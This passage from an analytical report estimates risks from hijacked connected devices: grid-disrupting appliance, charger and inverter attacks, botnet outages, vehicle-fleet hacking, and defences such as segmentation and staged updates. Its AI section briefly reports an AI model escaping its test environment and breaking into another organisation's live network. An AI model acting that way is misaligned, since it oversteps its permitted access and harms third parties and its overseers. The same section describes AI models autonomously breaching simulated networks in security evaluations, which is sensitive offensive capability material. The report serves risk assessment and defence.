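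1. Some points in A fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The gaps cut other points in A off from the main connected part of the network. The model counts these as failed too, along with their partners in B.
3. Losing those partners breaks up B, which takes out more points in A.
4. This repeats until no more points are cut off or none are left.

A later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), describes a case in which one failed power station blacks out more than half of the system.

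Let p be the share of points that survive the initial failure, a the average number of links per point, and x the share still working at the end. For randomly linked networks, the equations reduce to:

one network alone: x = p(1 − e^(−ax))

two that depend on each other: x = p(1 − e^(−ax))²

The bracket is the chance that a surviving point still has a connection to the main part. The pair's equation squares it because the point needs that connection in both networks. A single network falls apart when p drops below 1/a, and the pair when p drops below 2.4554/a. With four links per point, these thresholds are 25 and 61.4 percent. Solving the equations for a = 4 gives:

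| Points that fail at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

One extra percentage point of damage destroys the pair but barely affects the single network. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, also describes how isolated networks decline gradually while interdependent ones collapse abruptly.

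The collapse can also slow so much that it seems to be ending, then speed up again. If 40 percent of the points fail at the start, 53 percent still work after the first stage, 43 percent after the second and 39 percent after the third. When the share still working is near 30 percent, each stage lowers it by only one or two percentage points. The losses then speed up, and no points work after the fifteenth stage.

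The result depends on the assumption that no point has a backup, which fails if a server has a battery or staff can run a power station by hand. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, in a paper cited in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), found that the transition becomes gradual again when the networks depend on each other less. The sharp threshold also strictly applies only to infinitely large networks. When Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 points just below the threshold, some collapsed and others survived.

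A few highly connected hubs make a single network more robust against random failures, but they make a pair of dependent networks more fragile, because a hub in one can depend on a poorly connected point in the other. The model leaves out how much electricity a line can carry and how long each stage takes. It explains how a returning failure can cause a sudden collapse, but an analyst can't use it to determine how close a particular grid is to one.

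### Switching many appliances at once

A grid has to generate as much power as its customers use at every moment. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. A smaller surge in demand may leave the frequency safe but overload a power line. When that line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn.

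Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated what would happen if someone hijacked enough air conditioners, heaters and similar appliances to cause such a surge. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied with a simulation that included more of the grid's automatic protections. The device counts assume one-kilowatt air conditioners.

| Simulation | Grid | Change in demand | Devices | Outcome |
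|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | simplified model of western North America | +30% | 90,000 | all generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2004 | +1% | 180,000 | one line fails, no outage |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2004 | +10% | 1.8 million | 46% of demand loses power |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2008 | +1% | 210,000 | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand loses power |
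| Huang and colleagues | large North American region | +1% | 820,000 | no protection has to act |
| Huang and colleagues | the same | +10% | 8 million | automatic cuts to 5% of demand |
| Huang and colleagues | the same | +30% | 24 million | cuts to 25% of demand; parts of the grid run at different frequencies |
| Huang and colleagues | the same | −30% | 24 million | a quarter of generation disconnects, then the grid stabilises |

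The figure of 90,000 devices is misleading out of context because it comes from a model grid with only nine junctions and 315 megawatts of demand. In a grid the size of Poland's in 2008, with 21,000 megawatts of demand, raising demand by 30 percent would take 6.3 million air conditioners.

The most important protection that Huang and colleagues added is load shedding. When the frequency falls below a set level, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the generators running, but spare hospitals and other critical users. The team also added a realistic delay before overloaded lines disconnect. In *BlackIoT*, a line disconnects as soon as it exceeds its rating, although a real line can carry a moderate overload for some time.

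The two teams also disagree about the Polish result. Grid operators generally have to keep the power on after losing any single line or generator, a rule called N-1. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, almost four times the roughly 700 megawatts that make up 1 percent of its peak demand. Huang and colleagues therefore suspect that the Polish model did not already meet the rule. Soltan and colleagues warn that their cascades may be worst cases, because they did not fully model controls such as load shedding.

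The reply also has weaknesses. Huang and colleagues showed the effect of load shedding on the nine-junction model using a 15 percent rise in demand, half the size of the original attack. The main grid they tested is confidential, so other researchers can't repeat the test. They also assume that the hijacked devices are spread evenly and that every protection works as intended, but past blackouts have started when a misconfigured protection failed to act. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) presents more sophisticated attacks by someone with detailed knowledge of the grid, and challenges the conclusion that existing protections prevent large-scale harm.

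Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* that many systems for controlling frequency and shedding load rely on a communication network. If the same attack disrupted that network, these protections might not work.

Still, the reply is the better guide to a large, well-run grid, where an attacker would need many millions of appliances or a serious failure of the protections to cause a total blackout. Even without a total blackout, the automatic cuts would disconnect five percent of demand in the simulated region, or about 4,100 megawatts. If each home used two kilowatts, about two million homes would lose power.

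Operators can also leave more spare capacity on their power lines. In *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2019), the *BlackIoT* team calculated how to set the generators so that no line overloads even if an attacker changes demand by up to 8 percent at each location. On a standard model of the New England grid, this raised operating costs by at most 2 or 6 percent, depending on the method. A grid operator would pay this extra cost every day, whether or not an attack ever came.

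### Car chargers, batteries and solar inverters

A car charger uses far more power than most household appliances, and one company may control thousands of them. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos, 2026) combined Germany's register of public chargers with a reconstruction of the country's high-voltage grid. The chargers had a total capacity of 6,600 megawatts, and the largest 20 of the 11,201 operators accounted for 58 percent of it.

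In the worst cases, an attacker who controlled two of these operators could overload two to four lines or transformers, depending on grid conditions. An attacker who controlled ten could overload six to twelve. The N-1 rule only requires a grid to withstand the loss of one line or transformer. Kuroptev and colleagues note that many operators may buy their main software from the same few suppliers, so one flaw could let an attacker into several of them.

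These results describe a future fleet more than today's. The team assumed that 70 percent of charging capacity is in use at once, that every charging car can send power back to the grid, and that the attacker has complete knowledge of the grid. The study does not examine what happens after a line overloads, so it does not show whether the attack would cause a blackout.

Their defence is to divide each operator's control system into separate parts, so that someone who breaks into one can't reach the rest. If no part controlled more than 50 megawatts, the 20 operators would need 86 parts, and the worst attack in the most demanding scenario would overload only one line or transformer. A more complicated plan needed 70 parts. The separation works only if the parts don't share a weakness, which may mean giving each part different staff, accounts or even software.

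Stronger logins would not be enough. Chen, Jacob and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with Benign User Updates*, point out that a hijacked component can still send valid-looking charging requests because the system trusts it. The stolen Subaru staff account caused the same problem.

Batteries can absorb part of a sudden surge in demand because they respond within about a second. Maksud and Lakshminarayana tested this on a model of Great Britain's grid in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025). With 500 megawatts of batteries added, the grid could take a 50% larger surge before it automatically cut off customers. The model draws on a 2013 planning document, so the improvement is more informative than the exact limits.

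A home battery could help in the same way, but only while its owner or a trustworthy company controls it. An intruder who took over the maker's backend could use the batteries an operator was counting on in the attack. An analyst should therefore subtract any battery within the intruder's reach from the grid's reserves.

Solar inverters convert the output of solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Because they supply power and can also influence the local voltage, an attacker may need far fewer inverters than air conditioners to disrupt the grid. Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, found 66,379 inverters and related solar devices that anyone could contact over the internet. Judging by their software versions, 11,826 of these may have known flaws, although the team did not confirm that anyone could exploit them.

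The team then examined 571 exposed devices on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, with a combined capacity of 41.1 megawatts. They average 72 kilowatts each, about ten times a typical home system, so many probably belong to businesses. In simulations of the worst cases, the voltage at 18 of the island's 37 grid junctions fell more than 20 percent below normal, and six of 89 lines became overloaded. Voltages that low can damage motors and force operators to disconnect customers.

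No single attack would do all of this. Raymaker and colleagues calculated a separate attack for each junction and each line, and the worst attack on one is generally not the worst for another. They also assumed that the attacker controls every exposed device at once and left out load shedding, the protection that made a large difference in the reply to *BlackIoT*, so their results are upper limits. Hui (2025) reached a similar conclusion from Australian data in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, finding that a fairly small share of rooftop solar could be enough to disrupt the grid, but only with careful planning.

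Taking devices off the public internet helps even if some remain. When the attacker controlled only 30 percent of the exposed capacity on Oahu, the voltage stayed within limits everywhere, though four lines could still overload. The manufacturer Enphase told the researchers it was working to reduce its exposure, and the number of its devices they could find fell from 451 to 394 in four months. Installers also have to act, because they often create the exposure when they set up remote access. The survey does not cover inverters reachable only through a manufacturer's cloud service, and a breach of that service could affect many more.

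In December 2025, a real attack of this kind hit renewable energy sites across Poland. The intruders got in through control equipment exposed to the internet but did not cause a blackout. Raymaker and colleagues cite an estimate that a wider breach could have removed more than 1,000 megawatts of generation at once. The attack is good evidence that intruders can reach such equipment, but the effect of a larger attack is still a projection.

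### The Dyn outage and the larger floods since

The attack on Dyn is the clearest real case of hijacked devices disrupting a service that others depend on. Dyn ran part of the domain name system, which translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. On 21 October 2016, attackers flooded Dyn with traffic from the Mirai botnet. *IoT-enabled Distributed Cyber-attacks on Transmission and Distribution Grids* (2017) cites this attack in warning that hijacked devices could also disrupt power grids.

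For several hours, many people in North America and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix, Spotify, Reddit, GitHub or PayPal. The websites' servers were still running, but browsers could not find them. Computers that got no answer from Dyn resent their requests, which added to the flood of traffic. Antonakakis and colleagues, who reconstructed Mirai's growth, concluded that the attackers were probably targeting gaming services and hit Dyn's other customers by accident.

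Some users kept their access because their internet provider had saved a recent copy of the address. Such copies often expire within minutes or hours, so they only delay the failure. Websites that also used a second domain name company were better protected. The outage ended once Dyn could answer requests again, and the websites had nothing to rebuild. *Avoiding the Internet of Insecure Industrial Things* (2018) likewise describes the loss from traffic floods as generally temporary, but warns that even a temporary loss can have lasting consequences if it interrupts production or an energy supply.

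The floods have since become much larger. In May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity survived a brief attack of 6.3 terabits per second, which seems to have been a test of the Aisuru botnet. By October, Aisuru's attacks were nearly five times as large. US prosecutors say a different botnet, Rapper Bot, knocked X (formerly Twitter) offline in March 2025. None of these attacks seems to have caused an outage as wide as Dyn's. Many were brief, and large protection companies can now absorb far more traffic.

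Attacks can disrupt internet providers that are not the target. KrebsOnSecurity reports that most of Aisuru's attack power came from devices on American networks such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, which made it harder to limit the collateral damage. Suppose 500,000 devices together send 30 terabits per second, and one provider's customers own 50,000 of them (both device counts are invented). Each device uploads 60 megabits per second, so the provider has to carry three terabits per second of outgoing attack traffic. Its other customers may then have slow connections, even if the target is well protected.

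The size of a flood is therefore a poor measure of its harm. A small attack on a company that thousands of websites depend on can do more damage than a record one against a well-defended target. Such a company can also fail without an attack. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers many large websites, had a major outage in November 2025 because of a faulty file that its own system had produced. Its engineers had first suspected a botnet.

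### Testing a claimed cascade

Anyone who claims that a breach will set off a cascade should be able to name each link in it, how long the failure takes to pass along that link, what buffer stands in the way, and what evidence there is that the buffer fails. Take the claim that hijacked car chargers could black out a city, strand its robotaxis and so prolong the blackout:

| Link | Delay | Buffer | Evidence that it fails |
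|---|---|---|---|
| A breach gives control of enough chargers | seconds after the command | separate control systems; chargers not in use | none from a real attack on this scale |
| The surge cuts off the city | seconds to hours | reserves, batteries, load shedding | simulations only, and they disagree |
| Robotaxis stop at dark traffic lights | up to several hours | remote assistants; early suspension of the service | San Francisco, 2025 |
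| Stopped cars hold up repairs | minutes to hours | other routes; crews who can move the cars | one case of cars blocking firefighters on their way to a burning substation |

The claim is weakest at its earlier links, which have less evidence than the later ones. The whole cascade is also less likely than the failure of any one link. If each of the four links had a 50 percent chance of failing once the one before it had failed, all four would fail about 6 percent of the time. The chances must be conditional because one breach may remove several buffers at once. For example, an intruder who controls both the chargers and the home batteries makes the second link much more likely to fail.

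## Judging how likely a large attack is

Every estimate of harm so far assumes the attack succeeds. Researchers have shown that outsiders can gain access to whole fleets, but a large attack also requires someone with a motive and the means to turn that access into harm.

### What each kind of attacker gains

| | Stopping devices | Crashing them | Spying | Extortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | pressure on a victim to pay | almost nothing | footage and data to sell | money |
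| Insiders | revenge | rarely anything | data to sell, or control over someone they know | money |
| States | disruption in a crisis | casualties in a war | intelligence | money, for a few states under sanctions |
| Pranksters and activists | attention | almost nothing | amusement | very little |
| Researchers | proof of a flaw | nothing | proof of a flaw | nothing, since makers pay for reports |

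Criminals have mostly used hijacked devices to rent out internet connections, flood websites and sell footage. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that attackers do no more work than they have to, and that flaws several years old still earn them enough. Criminals could stop a fleet and demand a ransom, but there are easier targets. In September 2025 a cyberattack forced Jaguar Land Rover to halt production for weeks, without interfering with cars on the road. Criminals can also cause more disruption than they intend. After a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut a major American fuel pipeline in 2021, the gang responsible said it had wanted money and had not meant to cause trouble for society.

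Insiders need less skill than outsiders because they already have access, or recently had it. Police blamed a dismissed employee for the Texas attack that kept more than 100 cars from starting. Few people in a company can send commands to its whole fleet, but an angry employee with that access would not need to find a security flaw first.

States have the strongest motive for physical harm and have already attacked civilian systems. US prosecutors blame Russian military hackers for cutting power to parts of Ukraine in 2015. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives hidden in pagers that Hezbollah had bought, killing and injuring people across Lebanon. The operation shows that a state may spend years turning a product many people use into a weapon, although hacking alone could not have done this to ordinary pagers. In peacetime, states more often spy than attack, and a spy who used hacked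 cars to cause crashes would reveal that they had access to them.

Pranksters rarely plan to injure anyone, but they may not understand what they are controlling. In 2008 police in Łódź, Poland, accused a 14-year-old boy of switching tram points, which derailed four trams and injured 12 people. The case is evidence that individuals, not only states, would interfere with moving vehicles, although the trams were not a connected fleet.

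Researchers have found most of the known fleet-wide flaws in cars. Jason Hughes, for example, got into Tesla's servers and could send commands to any of its cars, including a command to move a short distance. Tesla fixed the flaw and paid him $50,000, according to Trend Micro. Such cases are good evidence that access is possible, but they are little help in estimating how often attackers get it, because an attacker would not publish the discovery.

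### The forecast of 3,000 deaths

In 2019 Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group working with anonymous car-industry engineers, published the best-known forecast of mass casualties. The group warned in *Kill Switch* that hacking one carmaker's fleet at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people, roughly as many as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The engineers first point to shared software, citing the Jeep attack, in which Miller and Valasek found 2,695 vulnerable vehicles during one short scan of the mobile network. They also argue that a hostile state might prefer hacking to bombs because it costs less, doesn't require sending anyone abroad and is hard to trace. According to KQED, Jamie Court, the group's president, said at a press conference that an attack might cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, which a hostile government could afford.

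Carmakers may also have too little reason to prevent an attack. *Kill Switch* describes each company waiting for the others to spend money on security. No company sells more than a fifth of the cars in the US, so the first large attack will probably hit a competitor, and new rules would then apply to all carmakers equally.

The death estimate has five steps:

1. A large carmaker sells about 3 million cars in the US in a year, and the attack affects one model year.
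2. The attacker secretly infects 80 percent of them over weeks or months, with software set to act at a chosen moment.
3. About 7 percent of American cars are on the road at 4 p.m. Pacific time on a weekday.
4. The attack disables brakes and airbags, and 80 percent of the infected cars on the road crash.
5. One person dies for every 200 crashes, the ordinary American average.

The number of crashes is 3,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.07 × 0.8 = 134,400, which gives 672 deaths at one death per 200 crashes. Consumer Watchdog raises this to 3,000 by assuming that disabled airbags, deliberate steering and overwhelmed ambulances would increase the toll to one death per 1,000 affected cars, or one per 45 crashes. More than three quarters of the forecast deaths therefore come from a multiplier that the engineers call reasonable but do not derive.

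The two figures of 80 percent are also assumptions, and they affect the result just as much. If the attacker infected 20 percent of the cars and 30 percent of those on the road crashed (both figures are also invented), there would be 12,600 crashes, with 63 deaths at the ordinary rate or about 280 at the higher one. An attack on five model years would multiply the crashes and deaths by five.

The engineers also do not lower the death rate to account for slow rush-hour traffic, where crashes are less likely to kill. Their forecast of 3,000 could come true if everything goes right for the attacker. It does not include the chance that anyone will try, which the engineers accept may be low. They compare precautions to home insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably never burn down.

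### What sceptics answer

Nobody has documented a mass-casualty attack on road vehicles, despite many demonstrations of vehicle hacking since 2010. The engineers explain this by saying that controlling a car's movement is not profitable. They expect such attacks to come mainly from terrorists and hostile states, with little warning.

An attacker must also do separate work for each model. *Kill Switch* itself accepts that an attack on one make would probably fail on others, because their hardware and software differ. This is a serious obstacle to attacks on brakes and steering, where an attacker must learn how a particular car's units communicate and test the attack on real hardware. It is a much smaller obstacle to unlocking or tracking cars. Shah and Curry got into two carmakers' systems through the same commercial login product.

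Terrorists also have simpler methods. In Nice in 2016, a man killed 86 people by driving a lorry into a crowd, which took no technical skill. An attacker who wants casualties would need a reason to spend months hacking a fleet instead. Scale and anonymity are plausible reasons for a state, but less plausible for a small group that wants credit for the attack.

### How much eleven quiet years prove

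The absence of past attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but a loose one. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). The highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing none is:

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

About 11 years have passed since the 2015 Jeep demonstration, so the limit is 3/11 ≈ 0.27 attacks per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in any given year is 24 percent. The true chance could be a thousand times lower, but 11 years without an attack are not enough on their own to establish that.

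Growth in the number of connected cars raises the upper limit further. Suppose the risk is proportional to the number of connected cars, and that this number rose steadily from almost zero at the end of 2014 to Berg Insight's 338 million at the end of 2025. That gives about ½ × 11 × 338 ≈ 1,860 million car-years without a mass-casualty attack. For the 583 million cars expected in 2030, the upper limit is then 3 × 583 / 1,860 ≈ 0.94 attacks per year, or a 61 percent chance of at least one. If most of the growth came late in the period, there were fewer car-years and the limit is higher still.

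The formula also counts all years equally, although a state's motive to attack depends on whether it is at war. The war in Ukraine is therefore more informative than the same number of peaceful years. Russia and Ukraine both have skilled hackers, but neither seems to have remotely crashed the other's civilian cars since the full-scale invasion in 2022. This is evidence that war between capable states does not always lead to such attacks. It is weaker evidence about wars between countries with newer cars, because many cars in Russia and Ukraine are old and unconnected.

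### What Ruter found in a Chinese bus

A manufacturer does not need to break into its own vehicles, so the risk it poses depends almost entirely on its motives. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, examined manufacturers' access to their buses in August 2025 (the date is from Newsday). Its testers took two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

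Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the manufacturer, Yutong, could access each of its buses directly for software updates and diagnostics. A Romanian SIM card connected the bus to the mobile network, which gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. The testers also learned of flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. An outsider might have used those flaws to get the same access as Yutong, but the platform's provider has since fixed them.

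Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they cover comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. Its account conflicts with Ruter's finding about the power supply. Promising to ask for approval also does not remove the ability to send updates without it. In January 2026, British investigators agreed with Ruter that remote disabling was technically possible, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Denmark, which had 262 Yutong buses, began its own inquiry.

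Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped a bus remotely, or that Yutong had tried or planned to. It also did not find that the steering or brakes could be controlled remotely. *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, a critical article in the German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, notes that Ruter tested two buses, while it runs about 300 from Yutong.

The comparison between the two makers is also weak evidence about China. The Dutch bus was safer from this kind of interference because it could not receive updates over the network, as Fortune (2025) reports. Many American and European cars can receive such updates, so their makers have similar access to them.

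Yutong would destroy its export business if it stopped the buses it has sold abroad, which is a good reason to expect restraint in peacetime. In a war, its government could order it to stop them anyway. Such access has been used in wartime before, on a small scale. In 2022, after Russian soldiers took farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, someone locked the machines remotely. Similar concerns have led some governments to restrict foreign suppliers.

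### How AI changes the cost and skill of an attack

AI lets people with less money and skill attempt a breach, as the discovery of the Romo flaw showed, though it gives attackers no new motive. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. In April, the best model had only just beaten a small, weakly defended network.

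GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, since 0.78¹² ≈ 5 percent. The test conditions matter more. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. In tests reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges on real software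 and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult class.

The companies that run these models can refuse harmful requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how far the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trailed the leading closed ones. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match the Zero Energy results by about the middle of 2027. The institute has warned that past gaps may not predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

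Slow repairs become more dangerous when AI can use a published fix to work out how to attack devices that don't have it yet. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model, GLM-5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A browser usually updates within days or weeks, whereas many owners of the KARR car alarm may never install the fix. However, Firefox's code is public and most car software is not, so the same method could cost more or fail on a car.

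None of these tests involved a fleet of vehicles. They are most relevant to the first half of an attack, breaking into the company's systems, because a carmaker's backend sits in a company network and Kaspersky's auditors reached one manufacturer's cars through a contractor's web application. They show much less about the second half, in which the attacker has to make brakes or steering malfunction at speed. The closest evidence is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An industrial plant has physical machinery, but a simulated plant does not show how a particular car responds to a false message.

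AI can also cause a breach that nobody intended, which the table of motives does not cover. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how an AI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into another organisation's live network. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in stressing the danger.

Defenders also use AI. Researchers at the security company Forescout used it to find 99 flaws in 90 hours in the networking software inside many small devices (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). They estimated that the work would otherwise have taken nine months. If that means one person working 160 hours a month, AI was 16 times as fast. Google's security company, Wiz, offers free AI scans to operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities*). OpenAI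 has given vetted defenders a model that refuses fewer security tasks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*).

Finding a flaw helps a defender only if someone then repairs it. A carmaker can fix its own server in hours, so AI that finds flaws may well make such servers safer. The owner of a cheap camera whose maker has stopped issuing updates gains nothing when another flaw is found in it. The number of skilled people also limits defenders. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws in October that strained the specialists who respond to attacks.

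### Stating the likelihood as a range

A useful estimate names an event, a period and a range, and gives reasons that others can dispute. "A large attack is likely" could refer to stolen location data or to thousands of deaths. The table gives rough judgements for the five years to the end of 2031.

| Event | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to at least 100,000 cars or household devices | over 99% | this already happens almost every year |
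| An attack keeps at least 100 parked vehicles from starting | 45–90% | two known cases since 2010, and more vehicles now depend on servers |
| An attacker stops at least 1,000 cars in traffic | 1–10% | partly demonstrated, but with no known case and little profit |
| Hijacked vehicles kill at least 100 people | 0.02–2.4% | needs a rare motive and control over driving |

The lower figure in the second row is based on two cases in 17 years, one in Texas and one at Intoxalock. That is about 0.12 cases a year, which gives a 45 percent chance of at least one in five years. The upper figure allows for larger fleets and cheaper attacks.

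There is no past case to count in the last row, so the estimate multiplies four conditional chances:

| Condition | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A capable attacker decides to cause mass deaths through vehicles | 5% | 20% |
| The attacker gets into a large fleet's backend or update system | 20% | 60% |
| The access allows control of driving in many cars at once | 10% | 40% |
| The attack kills at least 100 people before anyone stops it | 20% | 50% |
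| All four | 0.02% | 2.4% |

The result ranges from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 40. All eight inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and multiply again. The four errors are probably correlated, because a state with the motive is also likely to have the skill, money and patience to get past the other three obstacles. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and the range would be narrower.

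The first condition matters most for planning because its probability could change within days. If a war began and a capable state decided to kill civilians through their cars, that probability would rise to 100 percent, and the overall chance would rise to between 0.4 and 12 percent. A carmaker cannot redesign its fleet within days, so it has to choose its safeguards while an attack still looks unlikely.

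## Limiting how many devices one breach can reach, and recovering

A carmaker can limit how many cars an intruder reaches or what the intruder can do with them. The table ranks six measures by how much they would reduce the worst case in an invented fleet of a million cars. The ranking is partly a matter of judgement.

| Measure | Worst case with it | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
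| Permission check for every device | a stolen customer login reaches one car | testing every function on the server | staff accounts have wider access |
| Separate keys and servers for 20 groups | 50,000 cars | more servers, keys and staff | the groups share software, accounts or a supplier |
| Limit on mass commands | 1,000 cars an hour until someone notices | delay in a real emergency | the intruder controls the server that enforces the limit |
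| Staged updates with an automatic halt | 10,000 cars, if the first stage is 1 percent | repairs arrive later | harmful software waits before it acts |
| Driving controls kept apart from connected functions | a million cars, but nobody can steer or brake them remotely | fewer remote functions, more workshop visits | an overlooked connection |
| Local operation without the network | a million cars lose their app but still drive | an offline car misses legitimate commands too | a thief blocks the signal so that the owner can't lock the car |

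If the only goal were to prevent injuries, isolating the driving controls would be the first priority, because braking 10,000 cars on motorways would hurt more people than unlocking a million cars.

Permission checks take little work compared with the harm they prevent. DJI added the missing check for its Romo vacuums on its own servers within days. But these checks don't help if the intruder controls the server that runs them. A car could instead require a digital signature from the owner's phone, so that the server only passes the command along. The company would then be unable to unlock the car for an owner who has lost the phone.

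### Twenty separate networks

Vivek and colleagues simulated stopped cars in Manhattan and suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. If 20 networks each served 5 percent of the cars, a breach of one would have less than a 10 percent chance of splitting the city's streets into disconnected parts. If all the cars from one large manufacturer stopped at rush hour, the chance would be over 40 percent.

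Hackers who breached one network with 5 percent of the cars could stop about 6.5 cars per kilometre of lane, half the density at which the streets split into disconnected parts. At 6.5 cars per kilometre, the road-blocking formula gives a 100-metre block with two lanes a 12 percent chance of closing, compared with 40 percent at the density that splits the streets. Disruptive jams begin at 5 stopped cars per kilometre, so a breach of one network could still cause serious delays.

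Peter Yunker, one of the researchers, gave a simpler example in Digital Trends' *In the future, hackers could cause traffic chaos by stalling self-driving cars*. If Toyota made 10 percent of the cars and ran five separate networks, a flaw in one network would expose only 2 percent of all cars. This works only if the Toyotas in every city are spread across all five networks. A carmaker with one server per region would limit the damage nationally, but all its cars in Manhattan would still be on the same network.

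The networks also have to fail independently. Suppose an intruder has a 2 percent chance of breaching each of the 20 in a given year (an invented figure):

- The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent, so small breaches are more common than with a single network.
- The chance of four or more is about 0.06 percent. Four networks hold a fifth of the cars, enough to make a breakup of the city almost certain if they all stopped at rush hour.
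- If all 20 run the same login software, and an intruder has a 2 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in it, the chance of losing all 20 is at least 2 percent. That is more than 30 times the chance of losing four independent ones.

Shared staff accounts have the same effect. If one employee can sign in to all 20 networks, so can anyone who steals that login. A supplier that maintains all the servers is a similar weak point. Extra servers are probably a cheaper part of the remedy than different software for each network, because the carmaker would have to maintain and repair every version of the software.

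### Limits on commands and updates

In March 2026 attackers got into the software that Stryker, an American medical technology company, used to manage its devices. They used the software to wipe the devices, according to Petri's *CISA Warns Attackers Abused Microsoft Intune to Wipe Devices in Stryker Cyberattack*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), then advised companies to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping a device, and to limit which devices each administrator can manage.

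A fleet operator could require approval from two accounts for each stop command. An intruder could still stop cars by taking over both accounts, and taking over both is easier when they share a login system. A cap on how many cars anyone can command per hour would slow the intruder down. The cap should run on a separate system or in the car itself, which could block commands to cut the engine while the car is moving.

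Updates need a similar limit. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. It was available for 78 minutes, and more than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That averages over 100,000 a minute, so taking ten more minutes to decide whether to stop the update could have crashed another million. The Stack reports that the company now plans to test updates on a small group first, then release them in widening stages and reverse them if problems appear.

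The first stage has to be large enough for a fault to show up. If a fault affects one car in 1,000, a first stage of 3,000 cars has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that fails. Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch, because malicious software that stays inactive for weeks, as *Kill Switch* assumes, would pass through every stage unnoticed. Staging also delays urgent security repairs, and attackers can study the repair while most cars are still waiting for it.

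### Driving without the network

A faulty Jeep update got past both safeguards, staging and separation. On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent new software to some Wrangler plug-in hybrids, and drivers soon reported that their cars had lost power. A company representative warned owners on an internet forum the next day. Jeep withdrew the update, but many owners had already installed it, according to WardsAuto.

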